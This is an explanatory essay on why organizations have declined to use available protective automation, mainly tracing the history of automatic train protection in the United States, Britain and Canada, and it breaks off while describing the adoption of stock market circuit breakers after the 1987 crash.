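# Why organizations refuse available automation and what changes their minds

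## What does it mean to refuse automation that is available?

Protective automation is equipment or software that monitors for a particular danger and either warns a person or acts by itself to prevent harm. On September 19, 1997, a passenger train passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The passenger train had working equipment that could have braked it automatically, but nobody had switched it on. Stock exchanges, hospitals and the teams that defend computer networks have also left available protective automation unbought, switched off or limited to giving advice, sometimes for decades.

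### Degrees of refusal

An organization refuses automation when it decides, openly or tacitly, not to let available automation act. The simplest way is not to buy it. Thames Trains, a British commuter operator, decided in 1998 not to fit its trains with automatic protection, as Railway Gazette recalled in its coverage of the Ladbroke Grove collision. In that collision, a year after the decision, one of the company's trains passed a red signal and 31 people died. At Southall, the equipment was on board but off, and gave no protection.

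An organization can also refuse automation in part, by switching it on but limiting what it does. In alert-only mode, the automation detects and reports, and a person decides whether to act. In enforcing mode, it acts by itself, for example by braking a train, halting trade or blocking a connection. Staff can still refuse enforcing automation if they routinely override it (cancel or ignore what it did) and their managers let them. A single override is not a refusal, because the automation will sometimes be wrong and the person on the spot may have good reason to know it.

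Some devices fall between the two modes. The Quebec North Shore and Labrador Railway uses a satellite-based system that alerts train crews when another train or a maintenance vehicle approaches, and brakes the train if the crew does not acknowledge the alert on a screen. But if the crew acknowledges the alert and then fails to slow down, the system will not prevent a collision, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Rail transportation safety investigation report R24T0064*. Because the crew must still brake the train after acknowledging an alert, the system is closer to alert-only mode than its automatic brake suggests.

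The hardware also doesn't determine how much an organization lets it do. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compared the US Army's management of its Patriot missile system with the US Navy's management of AEGIS, a ship-borne combat system. It concluded that the Army's practice was biased toward the system and the Navy's toward the human operator, and traced the difference to doctrine, training and certification. So one has to ask whether an organization owns a piece of automation, which mode the automation runs in, and what happens when someone overrides it.

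### What counts as available

An organization can fairly be said to have refused automation only if it could have had it. Automation is available when it works in ordinary service and not only in a trial, when the organization can buy it, and when somebody has the authority to install it.

American courts considered a version of this question long before computers. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale came up off New Jersey and the last barge in each tow sank. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other northbound tows had taken shelter after their masters received the morning report or its equivalent. The two tugs had no working radio. Their owner argued that most coastal lines did not supply radios either, and in fact only one did. In the Second Circuit's *The Tj Hooper* (1932), Judge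 Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway. Hand wrote that a suitable set could be "got at small cost and is reasonably reliable if kept up", and that common practice was no defense because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

The case is not strictly about automation, because a radio only provides information and does not override anyone's decisions. Hand's reasoning still supplies two of the requirements, that the device works and that a buyer can get it at an affordable price. The question of authority did not arise, because a tug's owner can install a radio without anyone's permission.

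A railway company often gains little from equipping its own locomotives if it runs trains over another company's track and that company has done nothing, because the equipment on the locomotive has to work with the equipment along the line. US law therefore sets requirements for positive train control, the American form of automatic train protection. The trains of every railroad using a protected main line must communicate with and respond to the system there, including while they cross from one company's property to another's, according to *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, a page by the Federal Railroad Administration, the American rail regulator.

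Canada offers a current test case. American railroads have run positive train control on 57,536 route-miles since 2020, including 3,107 miles of Canadian National's U.S. lines and 2,118 miles of those of Canadian Pacific (now CPKC). Neither of these two big Canadian railways has it at home. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada, the country's independent accident investigator, writes that Canadian railways still rely on rules and on crews obeying them. The equipment works, and both companies have already bought it for their U.S. lines. The American company BNSF installed it voluntarily on its line in British Columbia, so a railway there had the authority to act without an order.

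The other side has a respectable argument. The American system suits American conditions, and a working group of Canadian regulators and railways concluded in 2016 that no single design would fit a network with such varied traffic and geography. It recommended fitting protection corridor by corridor, according to risk. That is a reason to begin with the busiest lines, but a much weaker reason for still having no binding rules or enforceable timetable ten years later. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Near-collision between commuter trains in Burlington, Ontario, highlights need for physical defences* (2026) rates the regulator's response to the Board's 2022 recommendation for faster installation on high-speed corridors and key routes as "Unsatisfactory". "Refusal" seems the right word for the two large railways on their main corridors, though it may not be for a small railway on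 a remote line.

An organization can appear to refuse automation when the technology is immature, or when it cannot afford the technology or does not know about it. The Association of American Railroads (AAR) says that each railroad had to develop its positive train control system from scratch after Congress ordered it in 2008, which implies that the technology was immature. The association represents companies that had to pay for these systems, so it has an interest in that account, but the dates lend it some support. Congress first set a deadline of December 2015, then moved it to 2018 and allowed further extensions to 2020. Deliberate delay by the railroads could also explain the later deadlines, and both causes probably contributed. Either way, a railroad without a fully interoperable system in 2009 was not turning down a finished product, whereas a railway that already operates one in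 another country cannot claim that the technology is immature.

A useful way to tell whether an organization can't afford automation is to see if its answer changes when someone else offers to pay. The FRA lists eight federal grant and loan programs that helped fund positive train control, and an operator that declines when such funding is available is not simply too poor. Ignorance is easier to rule out, since it should end once someone passes on the information. The Canadian safety board recommended physical backup protection in 2000, 2013 and 2022.

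### The four technologies

Automatic train protection continuously calculates whether a train can still stop in time. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026) describes the American version, which combines the train's speed, weight and control settings with an onboard database of gradients, curves and speed limits to calculate a braking curve for that particular train. If the train is about to go too fast or too far, the system warns the driver. If the driver does not respond within a set margin, it applies the brakes, and it can make an emergency application if the first is not enough. The driver cannot cancel this, and the train must come to a complete stop before the brakes release. The system usually overrules a driver who does not know that anything is wrong. In March 2024 a commuter train left a station in Burlington, Ontario, and passed a stop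 signal that neither crew member had noticed because the conductor was busy with a tablet and the driver with a fault in the cab. They expected the signal to be clear because, in their experience, the opposing train would already have gone by. It had not, and the two crews stopped their trains about 549 feet apart with over 400 passengers aboard. The Board counts this as one of eight such collisions or near-collisions it has investigated since 2023.

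A trading circuit breaker is a rule built into an exchange's systems that stops trading when prices move too far too fast. It responds only to price. On American stock exchanges, for example, trading normally halts across the whole market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and deeper falls bring further halts. The halt applies to every buyer and seller, including those who have judged the situation correctly and want to trade.

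Clinical decision support is software that checks a doctor's planned action against the patient's record. When a doctor orders a drug, the software shows a warning if it finds a recorded allergy, a dangerous combination with another drug, or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. The doctor can usually close the warning and carry on, though hospitals set up a few "hard stops" that block an order outright.

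Automated security response monitors computers, accounts and network traffic for signs of an intruder, such as a program that begins encrypting files in bulk or logins to one account from two countries within an hour. It can then cut a machine off from the network, block a connection or disable an account. This overrules both the security analyst who would otherwise have made the decision and the employee or customer whose machine stops working.

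These cases differ in how well they test whether organizations will hand over control. Train protection, circuit breakers and security response can all act on their own, so an organization that enables them gives up some control. Decision support gives doctors advice, so a hospital that installs it mostly gives up some of their time and patience. If doctors ignore the warnings, that is good evidence about how people treat a machine's advice, but rather weak evidence about whether hospitals would let a machine stop a prescription. Wide adoption of the software would also be weak evidence about that, for the same reason.

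### Unneeded interventions and missed dangers

Any of these devices can go wrong in two ways. An unneeded intervention is an automatic action taken when there is no danger, such as when a train brakes on a clear line or a security tool locks out an accountant who is traveling. A missed danger is a real danger that the automation does not act on.

Missed dangers and unneeded interventions are linked, because the automation needs a threshold for when to act. Suppose a security tool gives each login a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above a threshold. In one month, 20 logins come from intruders and several thousand from employees. With the threshold at 80, the tool misses 8 intruder logins and blocks 10 employee logins. Lowering the threshold to 60 reduces the missed intruder logins to 2 but increases the blocked employee logins to 60. No threshold eliminates both errors,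 because some employees log in from odd places at odd hours and some intruders behave quite ordinarily, so the two groups' scores overlap. Only a detector that better separates those scores can reduce both errors at once.

Train protection also has a threshold, set by the safety margin in the braking curve. A system designed for poor brakes and slippery rails will intervene early and stop some trains that their drivers had under control, while one designed for good conditions will avoid those stops but occasionally brake too late.

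The effect of an error depends heavily on the mode. In alert-only mode, an unneeded alarm briefly distracts someone. In enforcing mode, an unneeded intervention stops the train, and the American rule requires a complete stop even if the driver sees at once that the intervention was a mistake. This is a large part of why alert-only mode attracts cautious organizations. But its false alarms still do harm, because people who hear too many of them stop listening. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), a review of research on how people work with automated systems, Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of "disuse", their word for neglecting or underusing automation. They put much of the blame on designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the danger is.

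People can also rely on automation too much. Kahn and colleagues define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, either by doing nothing because no alarm sounded or by following the system when it is wrong. Their starkest example is the British Post Office, which prosecuted 736 people who ran its branches based on faulty accounting software, despite substantial evidence that the software was wrong. Since accepting automation can harm people, just as refusing it can, we cannot treat every refusal as timidity.

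### Who decides

At least three parties have a stake in whether protective automation acts, and they want different things. The organization pays for the equipment and for every delay it causes. The automation overrules the operator, such as a driver, trader, doctor or analyst. The public (passengers, investors, patients, the customers whose data a company holds) suffers much of the harm from accidents, usually without having had any say about the equipment.

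In the tug case, the owner, the operators and the people whose cargo was at risk were all different parties. The owner of the tugs supplied no radios. The masters had brought their own sets aboard, which Hand described as partly a toy and partly equipment, and the owner did nothing to see that they worked. The coal belonged to other companies, which had no control over what equipment the tugs carried. The operators had gone to more trouble over the radios than the owner had, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have put in to shelter had he received a report like that evening's. Operators are often less keen on a device that takes the controls away from them. Yet they may also be the people it saves, since they can die in the accidents it is meant to prevent, as both drivers did at Ladbroke Grove.

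An organization that weighs only its own costs will tend to buy too little protection, because part of the benefit goes to other people. The strength of this tendency depends on how much of an accident's cost the organization bears, through lawsuits, lost business or damaged equipment, and on whether anyone can decide on the public's behalf. A court can do so after an accident, as the Second Circuit did when it held the tugs' owner liable for the missing radios. A regulator can do so beforehand by issuing a mandate, an order that requires the automation, usually by a certain date. In Canada, that power belongs to the government department, Transport Canada, while the Transportation Safety Board of Canada can only make recommendations. Transport Canada aims to have regulations in 2026 or 2027, but the board does not expect them to reduce the risk much before 2030.

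## Why did railways run trains for decades without automatic protection?

In June 1922 the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated American railroads, ordered 49 of them to install equipment that would brake a train if its driver ignored a signal. The Commission had studied the equipment for 15 years and concluded that it worked. Most American main lines still had no automatic protection in 2008, when a commuter train passed a red signal in Los Angeles and 25 people died. British railways tested a full system in the early 1990s, gave up plans for the rest of the network in 1995, and fitted a cheaper system by about the end of 2003. In both countries the main argument against automatic protection was that it cost too much for the lives it would save. The figures often supported that argument, but it also gave railways a reason to wait indefinitely.

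### The order of 1922

Each of the 49 railroads had annual revenues of at least $25 million and had until January 1925 to equip one full passenger locomotive division, a stretch of main line worked by the same locomotives. The railroads opposed the order on five grounds. *Final Train Control Order Issued by I. C. C* (1922), a trade journal's abstract of the decision, lists these objections and the Commission's replies.

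They first objected that no device was developed enough to justify an order. The Commission answered with test results from three railroads that already used automatic stops on 149 miles of line. Their equipment used ramps, fixed structures beside the track that touched a part of each passing locomotive and could trigger its brakes. Inspectors from the Commission and from a railroad industry committee counted 659,875 operations, one for each time an equipped locomotive passed an indication point. The equipment worked properly in 659,043 of them. The other 832 ended in stops that the inspectors classed as failures or as undesirable: 418 came from faulty signals, 73 from the train control device and 341 from other causes. The inspectors also recorded 15 "false clears", in which the device indicated safety when there was danger. They seem to have counted these separately, since the proper operations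 and the 832 stops already add up to the total.

The device missed roughly one danger in 200. A false clear can happen only when there is danger ahead, and the device responded properly to a caution or stop signal about 3,000 times. The overall rate of one false clear in about 44,000 operations is much lower because it includes 656,045 proper operations at clear signals, where the device had nothing to do. Even with that miss rate, the device was useful as a backup, since the driver would usually have stopped anyway. The unneeded stops were a bigger nuisance than the headline figure suggests, because there were almost as many of them as of the 945 proper stops. The evidence at the hearing included differing classifications of the failures, according to *Automatic Train Control Hearing Is Concluded at Washington*.

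The railroads also said that they were already making every reasonable effort to help, and that they had not had time to test newer devices, which worked by magnetic induction without touching the train. The Commission gave them six months to choose a device, but noted that by the end of the hearings in April only a few railroads had arranged the tests they called necessary. It added that the technology would have been far more advanced if the railroads had acted in 1911, when an official board "pointed the way". The railroads' fourth complaint was that the order required too many installations. The Commission replied that it had chosen the lines by their risk of accidents, and that a good record so far did not justify an exemption.

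The fifth objection was about money, and it lasted the longest. The railroads said they could not afford the equipment. They wanted the Commission to find out first whether the same sum would buy more safety if spent on block signals (which tell a driver whether the next section of track is occupied), bridges to replace level crossings, or steel cars. The Commission agreed that most of these were desirable, but held that automatic control would "still be a necessary safety measure" when the railroads had finished them all. This reply is rather weak because it doesn't address the railroads' question about what to buy first.

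The Interstate Commerce Commission had evidence that collisions killed an average of 270 people a year between 1906 and 1921 and did $2.6 million of damage a year to railroad property. The railroads paid for only part of this harm. Over ten years, the Delaware, Lackawanna & Western paid $367,360 in death and injury claims for 12 collisions that automatic control might have prevented, including one that killed 39 people. The Rock Island railroad spent $235,789 to equip one 165-mile division, according to *I. C. C. Modifies Train Control Order* (1924). A company that counted only its own losses could easily have decided to delay installation.

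### Extension and retreat

In January 1924 the Commission ordered 45 more railroads to equip a division and told 47 of the original 49 to equip a second one, all by February 1926. Together, the two orders covered 94 of the country's 194 Class I railroads (those with annual revenues above $1 million), according to *Train Control Ordered on 92 Roads*. Six months later the Commission, which had already excused three of the newly named railroads, suspended the order for the other 42.

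The Commission also changed what the equipment had to do. In 1922 it had banned a "permissive feature" that let an alert driver prevent the automatic braking and carry on under the operating rules, because it reasoned that this restored the human judgment the device existed to replace. In 1924 it allowed the feature. Almost all railroad managers wanted it, and so did employee representatives, who agreed that stopping a long freight train automatically could be unsafe.

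The commissioners disagreed about the feature. John Esch, dissenting, wrote that it defeated the purpose of the device, since drivers often ran past stop signals and collided with other trains. Frank McManamy replied that no accident report showed a collision caused by the feature, although one railroad had used it since 1914 and another since 1917. He also argued that drivers seldom disobeyed a signal they had seen and understood, and that the device would still stop a train whose driver had missed a signal.

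McManamy was right about the record, but those two railroads had only about 126 equipped miles between them. A recent accident also showed that a driver could understand a signal and still disobey it. In November 1923, a driver near Paradise, Pennsylvania, passed a signal that limited him to 10 miles an hour. He understood the signal and could see another train half a mile ahead, but he continued at 20 to 25 miles an hour and hit it, killing a brakeman. An automatic stop that he could cancel would probably not have prevented the collision, and the alerting system on the Quebec North Shore and Labrador Railway has the same weakness today.

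Esch also accused the railroads of causing some of their own difficulties. Most of them had rejected the ramp, which the Commission had tested and approved, in favor of continuous devices that kept the driver informed between signals. These devices cost more than twice as much per locomotive as the ramp, and nobody had perfected them. In the Pennsylvania Railroad's 54-mile trial of one, the equipment failed 368 times in nine months, not counting a few false clears. McManamy defended the railroads' choice because ramps struck the locomotive hard at high speed, and debris or dragging parts could damage the ramps. The railroads may well have chosen the better technology, but that does not excuse how few of them were testing it.

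A more basic doubt was whether the equipment would prevent many accidents. Of the 172 collisions that the Commission's inspectors investigated from 1921 to 1923, McManamy calculated that only 34 resulted from a failure to observe signals, while 103 happened on lines without block signals. A 1924 paper in the trade journal Railway Signaling likewise argued that train control would prevent far fewer collisions than one might infer from general accident totals. If so, many railroads would have done better to install ordinary signals first.

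### The level-crossing argument

The Commission reopened the question with a hearing that ended in April 1928. Railway Signaling's *Signal and Train Control Hearing Ends* (1928) reports that most of the 168 railroads involved asked it not to order anything further at that time. R. H. Aishton, who spoke for the railroad executives' association, said that train accidents had killed only 10 passengers in 1927. That year 2,371 people died at level crossings, 32 percent more than in 1920, as the number of cars on the road had more than doubled. The railroads had spent $323.7 million on safety improvements in eight years, only $22.4 million of it on train control that the Commission had ordered. They wanted to keep deciding for themselves how to spend the money.

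The Louisville & Nashville said it could install block signals on 1.55 miles of line for the price of one mile of train control. Union Pacific complained that its train control had delayed its signaling program. The St. Louis-San Francisco reported almost no benefit from its installation, on which it had spent $243,658, plus about $22,440 a year for maintenance. The New Haven had no record of train control preventing an accident, though this is weak evidence, because railroads don't file accident reports for trains that stop where they should. Some companies were more positive. The Southern had equipped 2,718 miles of line, much of it voluntarily, and the Illinois Central submitted affidavits from 59 drivers who preferred its in-cab signals.

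The comparison between 10 deaths and 2,371 shows where people were dying, but not where another dollar would have saved the most lives. That depends on what it cost to prevent a death at a crossing. The comparison also leaves out railroad employees, who died in collisions too. The railroads could have supported their argument by calculating the cost per life saved for each use of the money. Without that calculation, the Commission had to trust their judgment.

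Railroads sometimes did spend money on the improvements they preferred to automatic protection. The Illinois Central spent $9.3 million rebuilding 130 crossings between 1922 and 1926. In 1938 it asked to remove automatic train stop from a 122-mile line and again said it could spend the savings better on crossings and heavier rail, but this time it offered "no specific program", according to Railway Signaling's *Train Control Petition Denied by I. C. C* (1938). The Interstate Commerce Commission refused, finding that the change would save money but make the line less safe, and that the law allowed it to consider only safety.

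The Interstate Commerce Commission's *Train-control devices* (1928), decided on November 26, ended the first American campaign to require automatic train control. The Commission would order no more installations for the time being, but it left its existing orders in place and told the railroads to work on standardizing their devices. According to *The Year 1928 in Retrospect and the Outlook for 1929*, railroads remained responsible for adding protection where their signaled lines needed it, but they could choose the means. The review attributed the Commission's decision to stop to its orders having already forced the technology to develop, and it advised railroads to act in 1929 if they wanted to avoid new orders.

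By 1954 more than 17,000 miles of American railroad had automatic train stop, automatic speed control or cab signals, which repeat the trackside signals inside the locomotive. Railroads then began replacing this equipment with centralized traffic control, which let one dispatcher set signals and switches over a long stretch of line but did not brake trains. They removed protection from more than 7,000 miles, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Communications and Train Control* (1994). In 1971 regulators let Penn Central remove automatic train stop from 1,720.7 miles. The arguments for such removals were that the equipment was worn out and that lines with it had been no safer than lines without it, according to Railway System Controls' *PC Can Remove Train Stop on 1720.7 Road Miles* (1971). That comparison is hard to interpret because railroads had tended to equip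 their busier and faster lines.

Poor maintenance had also made the equipment less effective. Many railroads had obeyed the orders of the 1920s without maintaining the trackside signals the equipment depended on, and the Interstate Commerce Commission had no power to make them do so until 1937. Even after that, the equipment sometimes failed. A collision at Dixon, Illinois, killed two people and injured 35 in December 1942, and the Commission attributed it partly to an automatic train control system that did not work as intended.

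An order the Commission issued in 1947 did have a lasting effect. It required automatic stop, automatic control or cab signals wherever trains ran at 80 miles an hour or more, so a railroad could avoid the expense by limiting its trains to 79. The FRA, which took over rail safety from the Commission, reviewed the threshold in 1983 and found no compelling reason to raise or lower it.

### From Darien to Chatsworth

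The National Transportation Safety Board has counted 154 accidents it investigated that positive train control could have prevented (NTSB 2021). The first was a 1969 collision between a commuter train and a work crew's train at Darien, Connecticut. The board can recommend safety measures but cannot order them. In 1970 it asked only for a study of automatic control at places where passenger trains had to meet other trains. In 1990 it put automatic control on its first "Most Wanted" list of safety improvements. After a commuter train and an Amtrak train collided at Silver Spring, Maryland, in 1996, killing 11 people, it called for automatic control on every line that carried passengers.

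The FRA explained in a 1998 reply why it did not require automatic protection. Passenger operators mostly ran on freight railroads' track and depended on those companies to equip it. The extra cost might also force passenger services to close and push their riders into less safe transport. This was a serious objection, since a safety rule that moves people from trains into cars can cause more deaths than it prevents.

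The Federal Railroad Administration had also made the cost-benefit comparison that was missing in 1928. Together with the industry association and a signal workers' union, it identified 116 accidents between 1988 and August 1993 that positive train control would have prevented, and it valued the savings at $34.5 million a year. The industry estimated that a national system would cost $843 million if it only warned the crew, $859 million if it also braked the train, and $1.1 billion if it replaced the existing signals. At that rate of savings, the $859 million system would have taken about 25 years to pay for itself, even ignoring maintenance. Almost all of the cost lay in working out where trains were and where they were allowed to go. Automatic braking added less than 2 percent to the price of a warning system, so its cost wasn't what held the railroads back.

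Burlington Northern tested a forerunner of positive train control on 250 miles of track in Minnesota from 1987 to 1993. The tests succeeded, but the railroad did not extend the system, because it was expensive and immature. A joint project with Union Pacific, begun in 1994, ended for the same reasons, according to *Positive Train Control* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. In 2004 the regulator again told Congress that the costs exceeded the direct safety benefits, though it expected the technology to become more affordable.

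Two disasters followed in less than four years. In January 2005 a crew at Graniteville, South Carolina, left a switch in the wrong position, and the next train ran into a parked one. Chlorine escaped from a damaged car and nine people died. The accident helped prompt a 2007 bill that would have required positive train control in some circumstances. On September 12, 2008, a commuter train whose driver had apparently been texting passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on. The crash killed 25 people and injured more than 100. The President signed the mandate for positive train control 34 days later.

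The Chatsworth collision clearly sped up the law, but Congress was already considering one. The law required automatic protection by December 2015 on main lines with regular passenger services and on busy freight lines that carried chemicals poisonous to inhale.

### What positive train control does and what it cost

Positive train control must prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, entry into track sections where people are working, and movement through a switch set the wrong way. On most freight lines, the railroad's central office sends data to a computer on the locomotive before departure, including a track map, the speed limits and the train's movement authority, meaning how far it may go. During the trip, the computer finds the train's position by satellite, and radio units beside the track report the signals ahead and the position of each switch.

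The computer uses all this to update the train's braking curve, and it warns the crew or applies the brakes based on that curve. Amtrak, the national passenger operator, uses a system on its Northeast Corridor that finds the train's position from transponders fixed to the track. The railroads mostly kept their existing signals when they added the new equipment, so they could still run trains by the old rules if it failed.

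The regulator itself estimated that the mandate would cost about 20 times as much as its safety benefits were worth. Over 20 years, it expected costs of $9.55 billion and safety benefits of about $440 million, according to GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010). Those figures use a discount rate of 7 percent a year, which gives less weight to future costs and benefits. At 3 percent, the costs were $13.2 billion and the benefits $674 million.

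GAO later found problems in the estimate. Much of the data came from a ten-year-old report, and the regulator had not tested how far its figure for benefits might be wrong. The estimate also left out possible business gains, such as better dispatching and lower fuel use, because nobody knew whether they would happen. GAO was not confident in the exact numbers but agreed that costs exceeded benefits. The benefits would have to be about 20 times larger to change that conclusion, and none of the flaws GAO found looks nearly large enough to make up the difference.

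Level-crossing accidents and trespassing accounted for 95 percent of American rail deaths, and positive train control does not prevent them. On these figures the railroads were right that the money could probably save more lives elsewhere. But Congress had no program before it that would have spent the $9.55 billion on better crossings instead. It was also responding to accidents in which passengers had no control over the danger, and people may reasonably want to pay more to prevent those.

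By the end of 2012 the railroads had spent $2.8 billion and installed about a third of the trackside radio units, but they had fully equipped fewer than 1 percent of the locomotives. They had to develop more than 20 major components, and the central office software was late. The communications regulator asked them to stop building radio towers while it worked out how to review the sites. The rail regulator had ten specialists and one supervisor to approve every railroad's safety plan. Of the four largest freight railroads, only BNSF, Burlington Northern's successor, expected to meet the 2015 deadline, and it credited its earlier work on the technology.

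While Congress put off the deadline, people kept dying in accidents of the kind the law was meant to prevent. In 2013 a commuter train in the Bronx entered a 30-mile-an-hour curve at 82 and derailed, killing four passengers. The line already had automatic protection, but it was designed to keep trains apart and did not enforce the speed limit on the curve. In 2015 an Amtrak train took a 50-mile-an-hour curve in Philadelphia at 106, and eight people died. Amtrak had left that section without automatic control on the basis of a risk analysis. According to the NTSB, the railroads met the final deadline of December 31, 2020, more than 50 years after Darien. The FRA put the full cost at about $14 billion.

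### Britain rejects one system and mandates another

Britain's modern debate about automatic train protection began after three trains collided near Clapham Junction in London in December 1988, killing 35 people. Automatic protection would not have prevented the crash, because faulty wiring had made a signal show the wrong indication. The public inquiry still recommended it, partly because drivers passed red signals in two other fatal accidents while the inquiry was sitting. British Rail, the state railway, set up pilot schemes on the Great Western main line out of Paddington and on the Chiltern lines out of Marylebone.

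British drivers already had the Automatic Warning System, which sounds a horn as a train approaches a caution or stop signal. It brakes the train if the driver does not respond, but a driver who presses a button to cancel the horn can carry on at full speed. Some drivers came to cancel the horn out of habit. Esch had seen the same weakness in the American permissive feature in 1924.

The full system closed that gap by calculating a safe speed and enforcing it. But British Rail and Railtrack, the new owner of the track, estimated that fitting it across the whole network would cost about £14 million for each death prevented, several times what the industry would normally pay. The government told Parliament in 1995 that the benefits did not justify the cost. The two pilot schemes continued, and the industry looked for something cheaper.

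The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) checks a train at a few fixed points instead of supervising it continuously. Two transmitters between the rails at a signal switch on when the signal is red, and any train that passes over them then brakes automatically. A second pair, some distance before the signal, checks the train's speed. The first of these starts a timer on the train, and if the train reaches the second before the timer runs out, the brakes come on. For example, if the transmitters are 20 meters apart and the timer is set to one second, any train moving faster than 20 meters a second (about 45 miles an hour) will trigger the brakes.

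TPWS often acts too late to stop a train before the red signal, but it is designed to stop the train within the stretch of clear track that usually lies beyond. A very fast train can run past that stretch, and the railway did not fit the system at every signal. Estimates at the time suggested that TPWS would deliver around 70 percent of the safety benefit of full protection. It could use existing signals and needed much less equipment, so it was good value for a network that had just turned down the full version.

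### Southall

The Great Western pilot of automatic protection should have prevented the accident at Southall in 1997, but the high-speed train from Swansea was running with its protection off. Its older warning system was also off because of a fault. The driver passed two caution signals without slowing down and saw the red one too late to stop before reaching the freight train crossing the line ahead.

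The public inquiry, led by the engineer and lawyer John Uff, devoted a chapter of its report to why the automatic protection was off. The operator, Great Western Trains, treated the equipment as optional, so a train could go into passenger service with it switched off, although no one had decided to abandon it. Fewer drivers could use it because training had lapsed. Privatization had divided the railway among companies that owned the track, companies that owned the trains and companies that ran the services, and there was a dispute over who should pay for the antennae that picked up data from the track. Progress reports on the project were misleading about how well it was going.

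A consultant had also warned the companies of the risk, estimating a 26 percent chance of an accident within ten years that automatic protection could prevent. Spread evenly, that is about 3 percent a year. A manager could reasonably expect any one year to pass without such an accident, but the risk over ten years was high for a serious accident that the railway already had the equipment to prevent.

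The refusal at Southall differed from the government's decision in 1995. The government compared the cost of new equipment with its benefits and gave an answer that others could check. Great Western already had the equipment on the train, so most of the argument about cost no longer applied. The company still had to train drivers, repair faults and make someone responsible for keeping the equipment on. The cost-benefit case against fitting it across the whole country did not justify leaving it off on a train that already had it.

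### Ladbroke Grove and the order of events

On October 5, 1999, a Thames Trains service passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and hit a high-speed train coming the other way. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years. The collision came two years after the Southall crash, on the same main line, and made train protection a national political issue.

Britain's decision to require automatic protection predated the Ladbroke Grove crash. The government had laid the regulations before Parliament two months earlier, in August 1999. They obliged the industry to fit TPWS, or something better, by the start of 2004. Engineers had been developing TPWS since the mid-1990s, so even the earlier crash at Southall can at most have sped up work already under way.

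Ladbroke Grove made it much harder to delay or weaken the program, and installation was largely complete by the deadline. It also reopened the argument for full protection. In 2001, a joint inquiry by Uff and Lord Cullen, the judge who investigated Ladbroke Grove, recommended that Britain fit the European Train Control System to its faster lines. The disaster affected how firmly Britain carried out its decision and what it planned next, but it did not cause the decision. Chatsworth played a similar role in the United States, where a bill was already in Congress, although that disaster came before the law passed.

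### Performance and the spread of European train control

TPWS, Britain's cheaper system, has worked well. Drivers still pass red signals, but since Ladbroke Grove no passenger in Britain has died in a collision caused by a driver missing one. The industry also improved driver training and the worst signals over the same period, so TPWS is not the only reason.

Even full automatic protection depends on a train's brakes and the grip between its wheels and the rails. On October 21, 2024, two trains collided near Talerddig in Wales and a passenger died. The line uses the European Train Control System, which continuously enforces a train's speed and stopping point. One of the trains was supposed to stop in a passing loop, but its wheels slid on slippery rails and it ran onto the single track beyond. Investigators found that the hoses that should have put sand under its wheels were blocked.

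The European system works much like positive train control, but it is also meant to replace the incompatible national systems that make it expensive to run a locomotive across borders. European Union law calls for it on the most important routes by 2030, but installation is well behind schedule. Small countries have moved fastest. Luxembourg has equipped its whole network, and Belgium, where 19 people died in a collision at Buizingen in 2010, aimed to do the same by the end of 2025. In Britain, commuter trains on the short line into Moorgate in London began running without trackside signals in 2025, while most of the network still relies on TPWS.

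## Why did stock markets resist automatic halts, and why did they adopt them after 1987?

An exchange can add an automatic halt to its rules cheaply, so the argument about cost that delayed train protection hardly came up in stock markets. Exchanges, brokers and regulators objected to the interruption itself, because a halt stops people from selling just when they most want to. Exchanges also competed with one another, and one that halted alone could expect its customers to trade elsewhere. The crash of October 1987 weakened the case against halts, because trading broke down anyway, market by market and without a plan.

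### An early limit and its removal

In 1982 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange began trading futures on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The value of these contracts follows the index, so investors can use them to bet on the whole market, or to hedge against a fall, without trading 500 separate shares. At first the futures price could move no more than 3 percent in a day. The exchange removed this limit in 1983, according to the Chicago Fed's *Circuit Breakers* (1998), and neither Chicago nor New York had a circuit breaker when the market crashed in 1987.

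In *Circuit breakers*, Moser (1990), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, writes that the limit was removed because "New York stock trading interests" objected to it. He does not give their reasons. One likely reason is that New York firms used the futures to hedge their shares, so if the limit had stopped futures trading, it would have left them exposed and sent more selling to their own exchange.

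The futures exchanges were not keen on price limits either. According to Moser's history, they usually adopted them when the government threatened to regulate. The New York Cotton Exchange set a limit in August 1917 at the government's request, and the Chicago Board of Trade made limits permanent in the 1930s while Congress was considering wider federal powers over the exchange. Moser concludes that price limits would probably not exist without that kind of threat. This is a strong claim to base on a few episodes, but the events of 1988 fit it fairly well.

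### How the markets stopped in October 1987

On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. Some big investors were using "portfolio insurance", a strategy of limiting losses by selling index futures as the market fell. Their selling pushed the futures below the value of the underlying shares. Arbitrageurs then bought the cheap futures and sold the shares, which spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York. Three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares that day, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion.

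The volume of orders overwhelmed the New York Stock Exchange's electronic order system, so arbitrageurs could no longer keep prices in the two markets aligned. By midday on Tuesday, many individual shares had stopped trading. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange and the city's options exchange then suspended trading in their index contracts because too many of the underlying shares had no current price. Rumors spread that some clearinghouses, the institutions that guarantee trades, might fail. The Federal Reserve supplied money to the financial system, and prices recovered that afternoon.

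### The argument of 1988

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), a panel led by the investment banker Nicholas Brady, recommended planned halts the following January. It argued that a pause would let firms settle their debts and find out who was still solvent, and would give buyers time to notice that shares had become cheap. It also argued that a known rule would discourage strategies like portfolio insurance, which depended on always being able to sell huge amounts quickly. The panel admitted that halts could trap investors and disrupt hedging, but said that violent markets would stop anyway and that a planned halt was better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

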